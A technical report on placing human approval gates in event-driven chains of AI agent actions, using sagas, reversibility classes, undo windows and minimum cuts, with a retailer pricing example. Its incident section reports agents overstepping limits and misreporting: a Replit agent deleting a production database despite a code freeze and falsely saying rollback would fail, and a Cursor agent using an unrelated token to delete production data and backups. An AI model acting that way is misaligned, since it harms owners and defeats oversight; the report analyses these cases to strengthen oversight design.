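# Where to place human approval in chains of agent actions that trigger other actions

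## How one agent action sets off others, and what an approval gate does

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. Companies connect agents to their databases, shops, mail and payment systems, many of which already react to one another automatically. A change that an agent makes in one system can therefore trigger emails, orders and payments in several others. Companies that want a person to approve an agent's actions before they take effect have to decide where in this sequence to require approval. A person asked too early cannot foresee everything that will follow, but if the request comes too late, a payment may already have gone out.

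### Agents and tool calls

A language model produces text, so it needs tools to act. Tools are functions, such as "update a price" or "send an email", that a developer makes available to the model. The model writes a tool's name and the values to use, the surrounding program runs the tool and returns the result, and the model then picks its next action. Engineers call each such request a tool call. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a pair, a = (η, P), where η is the tool's name and P is the set of parameters with their values. A call to change one price might consist of the name "update_price", a product number and the figure 18.90.

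That pair doesn't describe what other systems will do after the call runs, and Gupta and colleagues built a test around this gap. They used a free practice copy of ServiceNow, software that companies use to manage equipment, support requests and expenses. It has more than 4,000 business rules and 55 workflows that react to changes in the database. In their example, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee. The first assignment is allowed, but it brings the employee above three items, so a hidden workflow lowers the employee's security clearance by one level. That triggers a second workflow, which removes any equipment that now requires a higher clearance than the employee has. The agent receives two success messages and isn't told that either workflow ran.

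On 50 long tasks, averaging 13 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the goal 32% of the time, but only 4% of the time without breaking a stated constraint. When Gupta and colleagues also showed it a log of every database change, the figures rose to 58% and 30%. With the log, GPT-5.1 reached the goal without breaking a constraint 14% of the time, up from 2%. These rates are a poor guide to how often a current agent goes wrong in ordinary office work, because the models date from late 2025 and the tasks were written around hidden workflows. The improvement from the log is the more lasting result, because the log supplies information that the tool's reply leaves out. A person who approves a tool call by reading its name and parameters lacks the same information.

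### Events, subscribers and workflow engines

Business systems pass work to each other in two main ways, and the difference decides how easily anyone can put a person in between.

One way is for a central program, such as a workflow engine, to trigger each action. A workflow engine runs a defined series of steps, stores its progress, and can pause and resume. *Coordinated Progress*, a series of essays on how large software systems fit together, calls this orchestration, in which the engine sends a command to one service, waits for the response, and tracks which steps are finished, under way or still to come. A designer can read the process's definition to see what it does.

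The other way relies on events, which are messages that a system publishes to report that something has happened, such as "price changed". A subscriber is a system that reacts automatically to certain kinds of events. *Focusing on Events* describes components that signal when something changes and never send each other requests. *"Data Incoming!" Event-Based Systems and Self-Determination* (2011) explains that the sender of a request determines what should happen, whereas an event leaves that to the receiver, and the sender may never receive any sign that anything was done. Software engineers call a process built from such reactions choreography.

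Microsoft's guidance on choreography for cloud applications gives the example of a delivery company whose system publishes an event when a package ships. The system does not require any particular response. Services elsewhere in the organisation that were not part of the original design can listen for the event and email the customer, and another team could later add a subscriber without changing the delivery system. Microsoft also warns that services reacting to each other's events can produce loops, or a cascade of reactions to something minor.

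Nobody holds a complete description of an event-driven process. Particular's *Workflows*, documentation from a maker of messaging software, explains that seeing the full picture requires knowing how every service works inside. Google Cloud likewise says that such a system has no central source of truth and no single place to troubleshoot. Companies have good reason to accept this, because teams can change or replace their own part without asking the others. Running everything from one engine would make approvals easier, but teams would lose some of that independence, the engine could become a bottleneck, and developers might have to rewire it whenever a service is added or removed.

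*Coordinated Progress* points out that the individual services in an engine-directed process can still publish events of their own, so the engine's definition lists all of its own steps but not all of their consequences. This report therefore uses "chain" to mean an agent's actions together with all the automatic reactions they set off, whoever directs them. A designer can insert a pause between any two steps that an engine directs. Subscribers that react independently don't wait for one another, so a pause has to go either before the event is published or inside each subscriber.

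### A retailer's chain

For example, a retailer might have an agent that keeps its prices in line with what suppliers charge. The agent reads a supplier's notice (a1), matches the items in it to the retailer's own products (a2), computes new selling prices (a3) and writes them to the catalogue (a4). The catalogue then publishes a "price changed" event, and three systems owned by other teams subscribe to it. The website updates its prices (S1), the mailing system emails customers (S2), and purchasing places an order with the supplier (S3). The order makes the payment system send a deposit (S4). The agent's other option after a3 is to create a promotion (a5), which triggers the mailing system directly.

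| Step | What happens | What sets it off | Can the retailer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | Agent reads the supplier's notice | Start of the run | Nothing to undo |
| a2 | Agent matches products | a1 | Nothing to undo |
| a3 | Agent computes prices | a2 | Nothing to undo |
| a4 | Agent writes prices to the catalogue | a3 | Yes, by restoring the old prices |
| a5 | Agent creates a promotion | a3 | Yes, by withdrawing the promotion |
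| S1 | Website changes its prices | Event from a4 | Yes |
| S2 | Mailing system emails customers | Event from a4, or a5 | No |
| S3 | Purchasing places an order | Event from a4 | Yes, for two hours |
| S4 | Payment system sends a deposit | S3 | No |

As a graph, the main route runs a1 → a2 → a3 → a4 and then splits into S1, S2 and S3 → S4. The side route runs a3 → a5 → S2. The emails and the deposit are effects, meaning changes in the world outside the agent. The retailer can send an apology after a wrong email, or ask the supplier to return the deposit. Engineers call this kind of action a compensation because it offsets the earlier effect without erasing it.

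Suppose that at a2 the agent matches the supplier's line for a single ink cartridge to the retailer's pack of ten. The arithmetic at a3 is then correct but for the wrong product, and a4 writes a price far below cost. The catalogue accepts the write and returns a success message. As far as the agent can tell, the job is done, but the mailing system is already sending customers an offer of ten cartridges for the price of one.

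### What a gate does

An approval gate is a point where the chain stops until a person approves or rejects the next action. When the chain reaches a gate, the software saves the run and sends that person a request.

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, part of the documentation for its agent-building kit, describes a gate on a tool call. The developer marks a tool, such as one that cancels customer orders, as needing approval. The model can still decide to cancel an order, but when it calls the tool, the run records an interruption instead of executing it, and returns the pending call with a state from which the run can continue. The developer's application collects the decision and resumes the same run from that state. If the decision may take a while, the developer can store the state and load it later. LangChain's widely used agent framework works in much the same way. It saves the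 state, waits indefinitely, and passes the person's answer back to the place where the run stopped, though on resuming it repeats any code that came earlier in the same step.

A gate can also sit on a step in a workflow engine, such as Amazon's Step Functions. According to AWS's *Discover service integration patterns in Step Functions*, the engine issues a token, a random string that identifies the waiting task, then pauses for up to a year and continues only when an outside system returns the token. In the AWS tutorial *Deploying a workflow that waits for human approval in Step Functions*, the outside system is an email with Approve and Reject links, and clicking either one returns the token. The sample code reports both clicks to the engine as a successfully completed task, and only the text sent with them differs. The next step reads that text to choose a branch, so a workflow that ignored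 it would continue after a rejection. Both branches in the sample are empty, so a developer who copies it still has to write what a rejection does.

Reviewers also sometimes fail to answer. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, a worked example from the maker of another workflow engine, has the model propose an action, lets harmless actions through and holds risky ones for approval. If nobody replies within the default limit of five minutes, the run ends without carrying out the action. The run uses no computing power while it waits, so a developer can set the limit to days if reviewers need that long. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* allows seven days for an expense claim and then suggests escalating or rejecting it. Whatever the limit, someone has to decide what happens when nobody replies, and the safe choice for a gate is to block the action.

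### Tool call or workflow step

Most of these products support both positions, and it is easy to choose the wrong one. *Human-in-the-Loop* (Scanlon, 2026), a post for the agent framework Mastra, compares the two for an agent whose tool starts a workflow. With approval before the tool call, nothing downstream runs until the person agrees, but the workflow has no record that anyone was asked. With approval inside the workflow, the workflow can gather the facts a reviewer needs, then pause right before the risky step. The tool has already run by then, so this approval comes too late if calling the tool was the dangerous part.

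In the retailer's chain, a gate on a4, a tool call, holds back S1, S2, S3 and S4 together, even though the retailer could easily undo S1, the website update. A gate on S2 would be a step in the mailing system's process. It could show the reviewer the finished email and the number of recipients, but the catalogue and the website would already carry the wrong price, and the purchasing system would proceed regardless of the reviewer's decision. The mailing team would also have to build this gate, since the agent's developers do not control the mailing system.

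OpenAI advises developers to put checks next to the tool that creates the side effect. This is sound when the tool produces the effect itself, as with a tool that sends an email. But the retailer's agent calls a tool that changes a row in a database, and other people's software sends the email and the deposit in response.

Publicly shared automations seldom have a gate in either position. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, examined 6,003 public templates for n8n, a tool in which users connect applications by drawing a diagram. Each template starts with a trigger, such as a new email, followed by steps that call a language model, apply rules or act on outside services. The researchers traced the paths from each language model to any outside action up to six steps away. In 26.52% of the workflows, the model's output could reach such an action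 with no control in between. In another 41.80%, it passed only through automatic logic, such as a condition or a format check. They found a human approval step on the way in 167 workflows, or 2.78%.

The 2.78% may understate how often workflows include human approval. Many templates are tutorials or demonstrations, and companies may add approvals to the private versions they run. The detector also looked for explicit signs such as the phrase "manual approval", so it may have missed informal arrangements. But a workflow counted as human-gated if just one path had an approval step, even if another path reached the outside world without one. Tang and colleagues also couldn't trace effects beyond a template's own steps, such as another team's system reacting when the template writes to a database. On balance, the study is good evidence that designers rarely build gates into shared templates,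 but weak evidence about how well the few existing gates protect anything.

### Controls that are not gates

Product descriptions use "human in the loop" for several arrangements that never stop the chain. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) categorizes the ways people control agents and finds that only runtime approval pauses the agent so that a human can make a decision.

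Monitoring means that someone watches what the system does and can step in afterwards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, recommends three levels: let safe actions through, notify the user of recoverable ones, and block dangerous ones until the user approves. It calls the middle level a "soft gate", but this is monitoring, because the agent acts without waiting for the user's approval. The handbook puts sending an email at this level, as a recoverable action. That would be reasonable for a draft, but nobody can undo S2 once ten thousand customers have the message.

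An audit log records who decided what and when. It helps investigators and satisfies regulators, but it doesn't stop any actions. In Cloudflare's example, one command writes the decision to a database table and a separate command releases the waiting workflow. *Guarded Commits* (2026), a paper on approvals in language-model workflows, notes that when approval happens in an outside system, the log may keep the outcome but lose the evidence that the reviewer saw. The paper also stresses that a gate needs technical enforcement. In its main example, an agent that proposes changes to a code base must not hold a credential that lets it merge them directly, because it could then bypass the approval.

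A circuit breaker automatically halts further actions when a measured limit is passed, such as 500 price changes by the agent in an hour. It works even when no person is available, but it doesn't check whether any particular price is right.

### Six places for a gate

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build the software around a model, finds three common patterns: approval before an action, review after it, and a call for human input only when some risk signal appears. For a chain the first of these is too coarse, since "before" could mean before the agent starts, before it writes anything, or before a subscriber does something irreversible. Six placements cover the practical choices:

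- Plan approval: a person approves the agent's intended steps before it begins.
- Every step: a person approves each of the agent's actions, from a1 onwards.
- Before the first write: the agent reads and calculates freely, and a person approves a4 or a5.
- Before irreversible effects: a person approves the emails at S2 and the deposit at S4.
- Above a threshold: a person approves only when some measure, such as the size of a price change, exceeds a limit.
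- At the end: a person reviews the results after the chain has run.

Designers can combine them, and published guidance usually does. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends no approval for reads, one reviewer for low-risk writes, and stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. It recommends against requiring approval for every action because reviewers then start approving without checking. It classifies risk by the type of operation, the resource, and signals such as frequency and recent anomalies. Under such a classification, a4 could easily be classed as a low-risk write because it changes a few catalogue rows, which the retailer can change back. But the payment and the messages to outsiders come later, from systems that the agent never called.

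## Undoable steps that lead to effects that cannot be undone

The usual advice is to reserve human approval for actions that a company cannot reverse. To apply that advice to a chain, a designer has to define exactly what reversing an action means and decide whether to judge each step alone or together with its consequences.

Undoing a step means returning the system to its earlier state. This works only while nobody else has changed the result or acted on it. Compensation makes up for a step without necessarily restoring the earlier state. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a design guide, warns that writing the old values back can overwrite changes that others have made in the meantime. A compensation therefore has to follow business rules. For example, a traveller who cancels a flight may get only part of the fare back. In their formal model of compensation for databases,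 Korth, Levy and Silberschatz described a range from plain undoing to repairs written for a single application.

An effect is irreversible when nobody can undo it or offset it well enough for the people it harms. Deciding whether an offset is good enough takes judgement. An apology may be enough for a misspelt name in an email, but not for a false price that customers insist on paying. It also matters who can reverse the effect. Only the supplier can return the deposit, so the retailer should plan as though the money will not come back.

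### Sagas and the pivot

Database researchers worked on this problem long before agents existed. A transaction is a group of changes that a database makes either completely or not at all. A long transaction holds resources that shorter ones need, so Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting it into a sequence of small transactions and letting other work run between them. The database guarantees that either all of them finish or compensating transactions repair the effects of the unfinished sequence. If steps T1 and T2 succeed and T3 fails, the system typically runs C2, the compensation for T2, and then C1.

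Some steps have no compensation. Mehrotra, Rastogi and colleagues (1992), in *A transaction model for multidatabase systems*, studied jobs that run across several databases, and their model covers steps that the system can recover from either by compensating or by trying again. Zhang, Nodine and Bhargava (2001), in *Global Scheduling for Flexible Transactions in Heterogeneous Distributed Database Systems*, define three classes:

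- A step is compensatable if a later step at the same site can reverse its meaning after it has taken effect.
- A step is retriable if it is certain to succeed after a finite number of attempts. A bank deposit usually qualifies, because accounts have no upper limit. A withdrawal does not, because the balance may be too low.
- A pivot is neither. Their example is buying a non-refundable plane ticket, which the buyer cannot return and which may never become available.

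Compensatable steps should take effect first, then the pivot, then the retriable steps. In this order, the system can always undo its work before the pivot and complete the remaining steps after it. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* describes the pivot as the point of no return.

Sagas start compensation when a step fails. In the retailer's cartridge error, every step succeeds but with the wrong content, so compensation would not start. An approval gate can trigger it, because the software can treat a reviewer's rejection as a failed step.

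Given these classes, the best place for the approval gate is usually directly before the first step that nobody can compensate. If the reviewer rejects the run before that step, compensations can clean up everything done so far. If the reviewer sees the run only afterward, the step's effect stays whatever they decide. Among the positions before that step, a later one is usually better because the reviewer can see the results of more steps and automatic checks have already stopped some of the bad runs. Microsoft similarly advises designers to run irreversible steps only after all critical validations have succeeded, and *Guarded Commits* places approval directly before an external action that local rollback cannot cleanly reverse.

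This argument depends on the compensating actions working. Microsoft cautions that they can fail, and that manual repair is sometimes the only way to recover. Where compensating for a step would be expensive or unreliable, human approval should come before that step.

The database classes also need one change to fit approvals, where the point of no return is the first step that nobody can compensate, whether or not it is retriable. An email is retriable because a mailing system can keep trying until the message goes out, so a saga designer can safely put it after the pivot. But if the email contains a wrong price, reliable delivery makes the error more likely to reach the recipient.

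### One failing run

The agent's matching error changes the price of a pack of ten cartridges from the normal €145 to €17. Suppose a workflow engine directed the retailer's whole process in saga order. The catalogue write (a4), the website update (S1) and the supplier order (S3) would come first, because the retailer can compensate them. A gate would follow, then the deposit (S4) and the emails (S2).

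1. At 10:00 the engine writes €17 to the catalogue and records €145 as the price to restore.
2. At 10:01 the website shows €17.
3. At 10:02 purchasing orders 300 packs. The supplier accepts cancellations until 12:02.
4. At 10:03 the engine reaches the gate and asks for approval.
5. At 10:40 a reviewer notices that the price has fallen by 88% and rejects the run.
6. At 10:41 the engine cancels the order and restores the website and the catalogue. Before each restoration it checks that the price is still €17, so that it doesn't overwrite a correction that a colleague has made in the meantime.

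The deposit and the emails never go out, but the website showed the wrong price for 40 minutes, and some customers may have bought at that price. According to arc42, a reference site on software quality, reversing the steps of a saga does not erase the intermediate states that others have already observed. The retailer has to honour or cancel any such sales. If it expects many of them, the approval gate should come before the website update.

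The reviewer's speed also matters. If the answer had come at 12:30, the retailer would have been stuck with 300 packs. An unanswered approval request therefore needs to be rejected automatically while there is still time for the cancellation.

In the retailer's actual chain, no engine enforces this order, and the subscribers react as soon as the price changes at 10:00. By 10:03 the emails and the money have gone out, so a reviewer who arrives at 10:40 is too late to stop either.

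Restoring the price to €145 isn't safe either, because it is another write to the catalogue, which publishes another "price changed" event. Unless someone has configured the subscribing systems to ignore that event, the mailing system emails customers again and purchasing places a second order.

### Judging a step by everything it sets off

Zhang and colleagues' bank example shows how other people's actions can make a step irreversible. A job moves $100 from account a to account b, and neither balance may fall below zero. The withdrawal from a is compensatable, because the bank can pay the money back in. The deposit into b is not compensatable, because someone else may spend the $100 before the compensation runs, and taking it back would then push b below zero. Both steps would have been compensatable in an older kind of distributed database, because it restricted what others could do in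 between.

In an event-driven chain, the components that receive an event can do almost anything in response. A step is reversible only if someone can undo or compensate for its own result in time, along with every reaction it automatically sets off, directly or indirectly. One irreversible effect anywhere downstream makes the original step irreversible, even if the step's own result can be undone.

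| Step | Judged alone | Judged with its automatic reactions |
|---|---|---|
| a4, catalogue write | Reversible | Irreversible, through S2 and S4 |
| a5, promotion | Reversible | Irreversible, through S2 |
| S1, website update | Reversible | Reversible, until a customer buys |
| S2, emails | Irreversible | Irreversible |
| S3, supplier order | Reversible for two hours | Irreversible, through S4 |
| S4, deposit | Irreversible | Irreversible |

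Only automatic reactions count here. The price calculation at a3 leads to a4 only if the agent makes another tool call, and the developer can hold that call at a gate. For the same reason, a4 would become reversible if the mailing and payment teams both put gates before their own steps. So whether a write is reversible depends on both the write itself and where the gates are.

The weak point of this method is the list of reactions, because a single new subscriber can make a previously reversible write irreversible. A cautious designer could treat every event with unknown subscribers as irreversible, but in a large company that would require human approval for most writes to shared systems.

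An easier remedy is to delay other systems' reactions to the change. Microsoft describes a "semantic lock", a marker showing that an update is still in progress. The agent could write €17 as a pending price, and subscribers would ignore it until someone approved it. This works only if every subscriber checks the marker, so it would be safer for the catalogue to publish no event for a pending price.

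Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, built such a holding area for files. Their system, YoloFS, stages an agent's changes and leaves the original files alone until the user commits the result. It also takes snapshots, so the agent can inspect what each command did and return to an earlier state. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent detected and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, it treated the changes as part of the task, but they were still staged, so the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99%) and needed fewer interactions with the user.

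Staging keeps file changes reversible until the user commits them. An approval step at the commit can show the reviewer the finished changes instead of a command whose effects they would have to guess. Staging covers only the file system, though, so if a program sends an email or calls a payment service during the task, discarding the staged changes won't undo that.

### Labels on single actions

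Many products decide which actions need approval by labelling each one in advance. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a careful version, built at Microsoft Research for an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. The developer labels each type of action as always, never or maybe irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the user must approve it. Scrolling a page is never irreversible, so it runs at once. Clicking a button is maybe irreversible, since the effect depends on the button. For each action labelled "maybe", a second language model decides whether the user has to approve it.

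The middle label improves on a plain yes-or-no list, because the same click can open a menu or place an order. But suppose the agent changes the cartridge price through the catalogue's web page and is about to click "Save". The judging model receives the page and the proposed click, and neither shows that three other systems subscribe to the catalogue. With only this information, even a good model could reasonably judge that a saved price is easy to change back.

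The "never" label carries more risk because those actions skip the judge. Scrolling doesn't trigger other actions, but adding a tag to a customer's record can, even though it looks nearly as harmless. For example, a marketing system may send a series of emails to everyone who has that tag.

Zhong and colleagues found the same weakness in filters that allow or block a coding agent's commands by their text. In 52 of the 290 public reports of file misuse they analysed, a filter failed because it did not check a command's effects. In one of their illustrations, a user approves an ordinary command to build a program, but the build uses a malicious component and quietly reads the user's login key and changes a configuration file.

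Labels can still work when actions trigger other actions if each label describes a tool in a particular environment and everything it triggers there. The retailer would label a4 "always irreversible" in the live catalogue and "never irreversible" in a test copy with no subscribers. Someone would have to revise the label whenever a team added a subscriber or a gate. The judging model could help with unclear cases if it had the list of subscribers, much as the log of database changes helped the agents in Gupta and colleagues' test.

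### Cases near the boundary

The supplier order can be cancelled for two hours, but placing it triggers the deposit immediately. Cancelling in that time stops the goods but doesn't recover the money. For cancellation to undo both the order and the deposit, the payment system would have to wait until the two hours had passed before paying.

An email in a delay queue is fully undoable, more so than most database changes, because nobody outside has seen it. With a 30-minute delay on S2, the retailer could delete the cartridge offer without a trace at any time before 10:30. At 10:30 the offer is sent automatically and can no longer be undone. The delay helps only if someone checks the queue or something raises an alarm before then.

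Disclosed information is harder to deal with. As Zhong and colleagues put it, "a leaked credential cannot be unread". The owner can often cancel the credential and issue a new one, which makes the leaked copy useless from then on, but a customer's medical history cannot be replaced. The risk of disclosure also complicates the common advice to let agents read freely. Reading changes nothing in the database, but once an agent has read confidential data, any later message to an outsider, however routine it looks, may irreversibly disclose it.

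The owner can normally compensate for a deletion by restoring a backup, but not if the deletion also removes the backups. A step counts as compensatable only if its compensation does not depend on anything the step can destroy.

Among the public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 40% of those with a known outcome ended in permanent loss: 23% lost all the affected data and 17% lost part of it. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to reverse. People are more likely to report serious losses than quick recoveries, so these figures are weak evidence of how often agents destroy data. Still, they show that a gate policy can't safely assume that lost data can be restored from backup.

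### Three deletions of production data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin of SaaStr was building software with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs programs. The agent deleted his production database, which held live data, even though he had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change. According to SFist (2025), it had also ignored an instruction to show all proposed changes before implementing them. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, but in a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the rollback did work.

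The freeze and the instruction were only text that the agent was supposed to follow, so neither could stop a command. Had the software paused for approval, Lemkin would have had reason to refuse even without understanding the database, since any change violated the freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate development databases from production ones, which removes the danger without relying on a reviewer. The agent's false statement about the rollback also shows that an agent's own opinion is not a sound basis for deciding which actions are reversible.

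In the next case, on 26 February 2026, a person did see the destructive command and let it run. Alexey Grigorev, the founder of the course site DataTalks.Club, described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, on alexeyondata, and Rootly's interview with him, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, gives more detail. He was using Claude Code, a coding agent, with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a state file listing everything it manages, and Grigorev had left his on an old computer.

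Without a state file, Terraform had no record of any existing resources, so the agent's plan listed about a hundred to create, where Grigorev expected five or six. He had switched off permission requests, so the agent was already creating them when he stopped it. He told it to delete only the new duplicates, leave production alone and show him the list first. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive containing the old state file. The agent unpacked it into the working folder without his noticing, so Terraform's list of managed resources now included the production systems.

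The agent then proposed a cleaner way to finish, "terraform destroy", which deletes everything on the list. Grigorev agreed because it made sense to remove temporary resources with the tool that had created them. The command deleted the network, the servers, the backup snapshots he had counted on, and the database, which had 1,943,200 rows in one table. AWS, his cloud provider, found a copy of the database that he could not see from his account and restored it 24 hours later.

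The pivot rule would have placed an approval gate directly before the destroy command, but Grigorev would probably have approved it. The command and the agent's explanation both suggested a harmless clean-up, and the reason to refuse was in the state file. A list of the resources to be destroyed would have included the production database. Grigorev now has a plan generated first, reviews it himself and runs the commands by hand. Unpacking the archive was easy to undo, but it changed what the next command would destroy, and a label on either action alone would have missed this.

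The third deletion happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. In an unrelated file, it found an access token that Crane's team had created for managing web addresses, but which also allowed deletions.

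In nine seconds, a single request to Railway's API, which required no confirmation, deleted the production database and the backups stored in the same volume. When asked to explain, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. PocketOS had written safety rules for the project, and Cursor's instructions prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user requested them.

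A reviewer asked to approve the deletion would have had good reason to refuse, because nobody had requested a deletion and the task concerned a credential. But the request identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, so a reviewer who shared the agent's belief that the volume belonged to staging might still have approved. A useful request would have named the environment, the database and the backups.

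Railway later recovered the data, as Crane confirmed in a message of 27 April that Tom's Hardware published. The recovery could not undo the harm the loss had already caused. People who came to collect rental cars on the Saturday after the deletion found that the companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

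The owners in all three cases eventually got their data back, but none of them could have known at the moment of deletion that they would. Two depended on their provider's copies, which they could not see. A company deciding where to put a gate should count a deletion as reversible only if it has practised the recovery. On Grigorev's site, a program now does this every night by building a fresh database from the latest backup and running a query on it.

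### A gate or an undo window

In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that customers already had 48 hours to change their minds after deleting a volume from the web dashboard, but the same deletion through the programming interface took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface and to the backups.

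An undo window lets an action proceed and keeps it reversible for a fixed time. If nobody responds in that time, the action becomes permanent, whereas a well-designed approval gate would block it. Reviewers spend no time on correct actions, but someone must notice the wrong ones before the window closes.

A rough calculation makes the trade-off clearer. Let p be the share of actions that are wrong, L the loss from a wrong action that stands, and r the cost of reviewing one action, including the delay. The catch rate c is the share of wrong actions that a reviewer stops. For the window, q is the share of wrong actions that someone notices in time, and u is the cost of reversing one, including any harm done in the meantime. Ignoring the cost of wrongly rejected actions, the expected cost per action is

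- with a gate: r + p(1 − c)L
- with an undo window: p[qu + (1 − q)L]

The window is therefore cheaper when p[(c − q)L + qu] < r.

Suppose 1% of deletions are wrong, a wrong deletion costs €5,000 if it becomes permanent and €50 if it is reversed, and reviewing a deletion beforehand costs €5 and catches 80% of errors. An undo window is then cheaper than prior review if someone notices at least 71% of the wrong deletions in time. If harm during the window raises the cost of reversal to €2,000, prior review is cheaper even when someone notices every error. These figures are invented, and a company would have to measure its own. The chance of noticing an error and the harm done before it is reversed affect the result most.

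An undo window often suits data deletion, because people quickly notice a missing database. Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, and with a 48-hour window he could have reversed the deletion at that point. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where this was known. They noticed later in 10% and remained unaware in 8%, typically because the agent had silently leaked a credential. An undo window would not help with such a leak even if the user noticed it, because the credential would already be exposed.

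The window also has to cover every way the agent can act, which Railway's did not, and the agent must not be able to shorten it. Grigorev has switched on deletion protection at AWS, but he notes on alexeyondata that anyone with the right access can still disable it with a command.

Delaying the emails at S2 would be little trouble for the retailer, but a mistaken offer of ten cartridges for the price of one causes no error message or outage, so customers would probably be the first to notice, after the delay had ended. A person should therefore approve unusual offers before they go out. The delay would still let the reviewer cancel the emails if they realized the mistake a few minutes later. The deposit at S4 leaves no time to cancel, because the money moves at once.

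## Gating the trigger or gating the effect

A gate before an irreversible step protects it only if every route to that step passes through the gate. The retailer's mailing system reacts to both price changes and promotions, so a person who approves every price change will still miss the emails that promotions trigger. Graph theory helps designers check whether their gates block every route to an effect. It also helps them choose between a trigger gate, which holds the action that starts the reactions, and an effect gate, which sits directly before an effect such as an email or a payment.

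### Dominators and cuts

A chain can be drawn as a directed graph in which each step is a node and an arrow runs from one step to another if the first can trigger the second. A node dominates an effect if every path from the start to that effect passes through the node. A set of gates is a cut if every path to the chosen effects passes through at least one gate. Coverage therefore requires either one gate on a dominating node or several gates that form a cut.

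The retailer wants to protect two effects, the emails (S2) and the deposit (S4). The catalogue write (a4) dominates S4, because only an order leads to a deposit and only a catalogue write leads to an order. It doesn't dominate S2, because creating a promotion can also lead to the emails (a3 → a5 → S2). The price calculation (a3) dominates both effects, so one gate right after it, before the agent writes a price or creates a promotion, covers both. Two gates directly before S2 and S4 would also cover them.

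A designer can test a set of gates by deleting the gated steps from the graph and checking which effects remain reachable. *Agentproof* (2026), a tool that checks agent workflows before they run, automates this test. It removes the human approval steps, searches from the start, and returns a path to any sensitive tool it can still reach. If only a4 were gated, this search would find the path a1 → a2 → a3 → a5 → S2. The test is stricter than the one Tang and colleagues used to count human-gated templates.

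### The cheapest cut

Most chains can be gated in several ways, some of which need far more reviews than others. Suppose the agent handles 200 supplier notices a day and responds to each with one catalogue write or one promotion. Most of the price changes are too small to trigger an email or an order, so these 200 actions lead to only 20 mailings and 10 deposits.

| Gates | Covers the emails (S2)? | Covers the deposit (S4)? | Reviews a day |
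|---|---|---|---|
| After a3 | Yes | Yes | 200 |
| On a4 only | No | Yes | Up to 200 |
| On a4 and a5 | Yes | Yes | 200 |
| On S2 and S4 | Yes | Yes | 30 |

At these volumes, the two effect gates need the fewest reviews because most notices never lead to anything irreversible. If the mailing system began sending a separate mailing to each customer group and the number of mailings rose to 250 a day, the effect gates would need 260 reviews a day, and the single gate after a3 would need fewer.

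A designer can compare the cuts in this small graph by hand. In a company with hundreds of automations, each extra step doubles the number of possible gate combinations, so the designer needs a minimum-cut algorithm. The usual method treats steps as pipes. A step's capacity is the number of daily reviews that a gate there would need, and a step where nobody can build a gate gets infinite capacity. All the effects drain into one artificial end point, so that a single calculation covers them together. The algorithm then works as follows:

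1. Find a route from the start to the end point on which every step has capacity left.
2. Send as much flow along it as its narrowest step allows, and subtract that amount from the capacity of each step on the route.
3. Repeat until no route remains, redirecting earlier flow where this opens a new route.
4. Find the full steps that separate the end point from everything the flow can still reach. These are the places for the gates.

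All flow has to pass through every cut, so the total flow can't exceed the capacity of any cut. When the algorithm stops, the full steps form a cut whose capacity equals the flow, so no cut has a smaller capacity.

In the retailer's graph, a flow of 10 through a4, S3 and S4 fills both the order and the deposit. Another 20 through a4 and S2 fills the emails. No route remains, and the total flow is 30, so no set of gates can cover both effects with fewer than 30 reviews a day. A gate on the order (S3) would require as many reviews as one on the deposit, because each order leads to one deposit. The deposit gate lets the reviewer see the completed order, but the reviewer has to answer within two hours, while purchasing can still cancel the order.

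*PACE* (2026) uses a minimum cut to keep unsafe data out of an agent's tool calls. It compares the weight of blocking the call with the total weight of blocking every unsafe input, and blocks the call if the two are equal. If it can do neither, it refuses the call. The same rule would suit approvals. If it isn't possible to build a set of gates that covers an effect, the agent shouldn't have access to anything that triggers it.

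Some controls block several connections at once. Revoking a credential, for example, stops every action that uses it. *Airlock* (2026), a method for containing a multi-agent system that is already running, treats choosing among such controls as a minimum-cost cut. One flow calculation is guaranteed to find the best choice if two conditions hold. Each control must amount to blocking connections into or out of a single component, and any two controls at the same place must block either entirely different connections or sets where one contains the other.

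### One early decision or several late ones

The number of reviews is only part of a placement's total cost, which a later section calculates for this workflow. A reviewer at the trigger also has different information and different power to prevent harm than a reviewer at the effect.

With a gate after a3, the reviewer sees the mistaken proposal to change the cartridge price from €145 to €17 before it has any consequences. A rejection prevents every reaction, including any that the agent's developers don't know about. But the reviewer sees only the price, so to judge the risk they have to know that it would trigger an offer to customers and an order for 300 packs. They would also have to make this judgment 200 times a day, mostly for changes that trigger neither.

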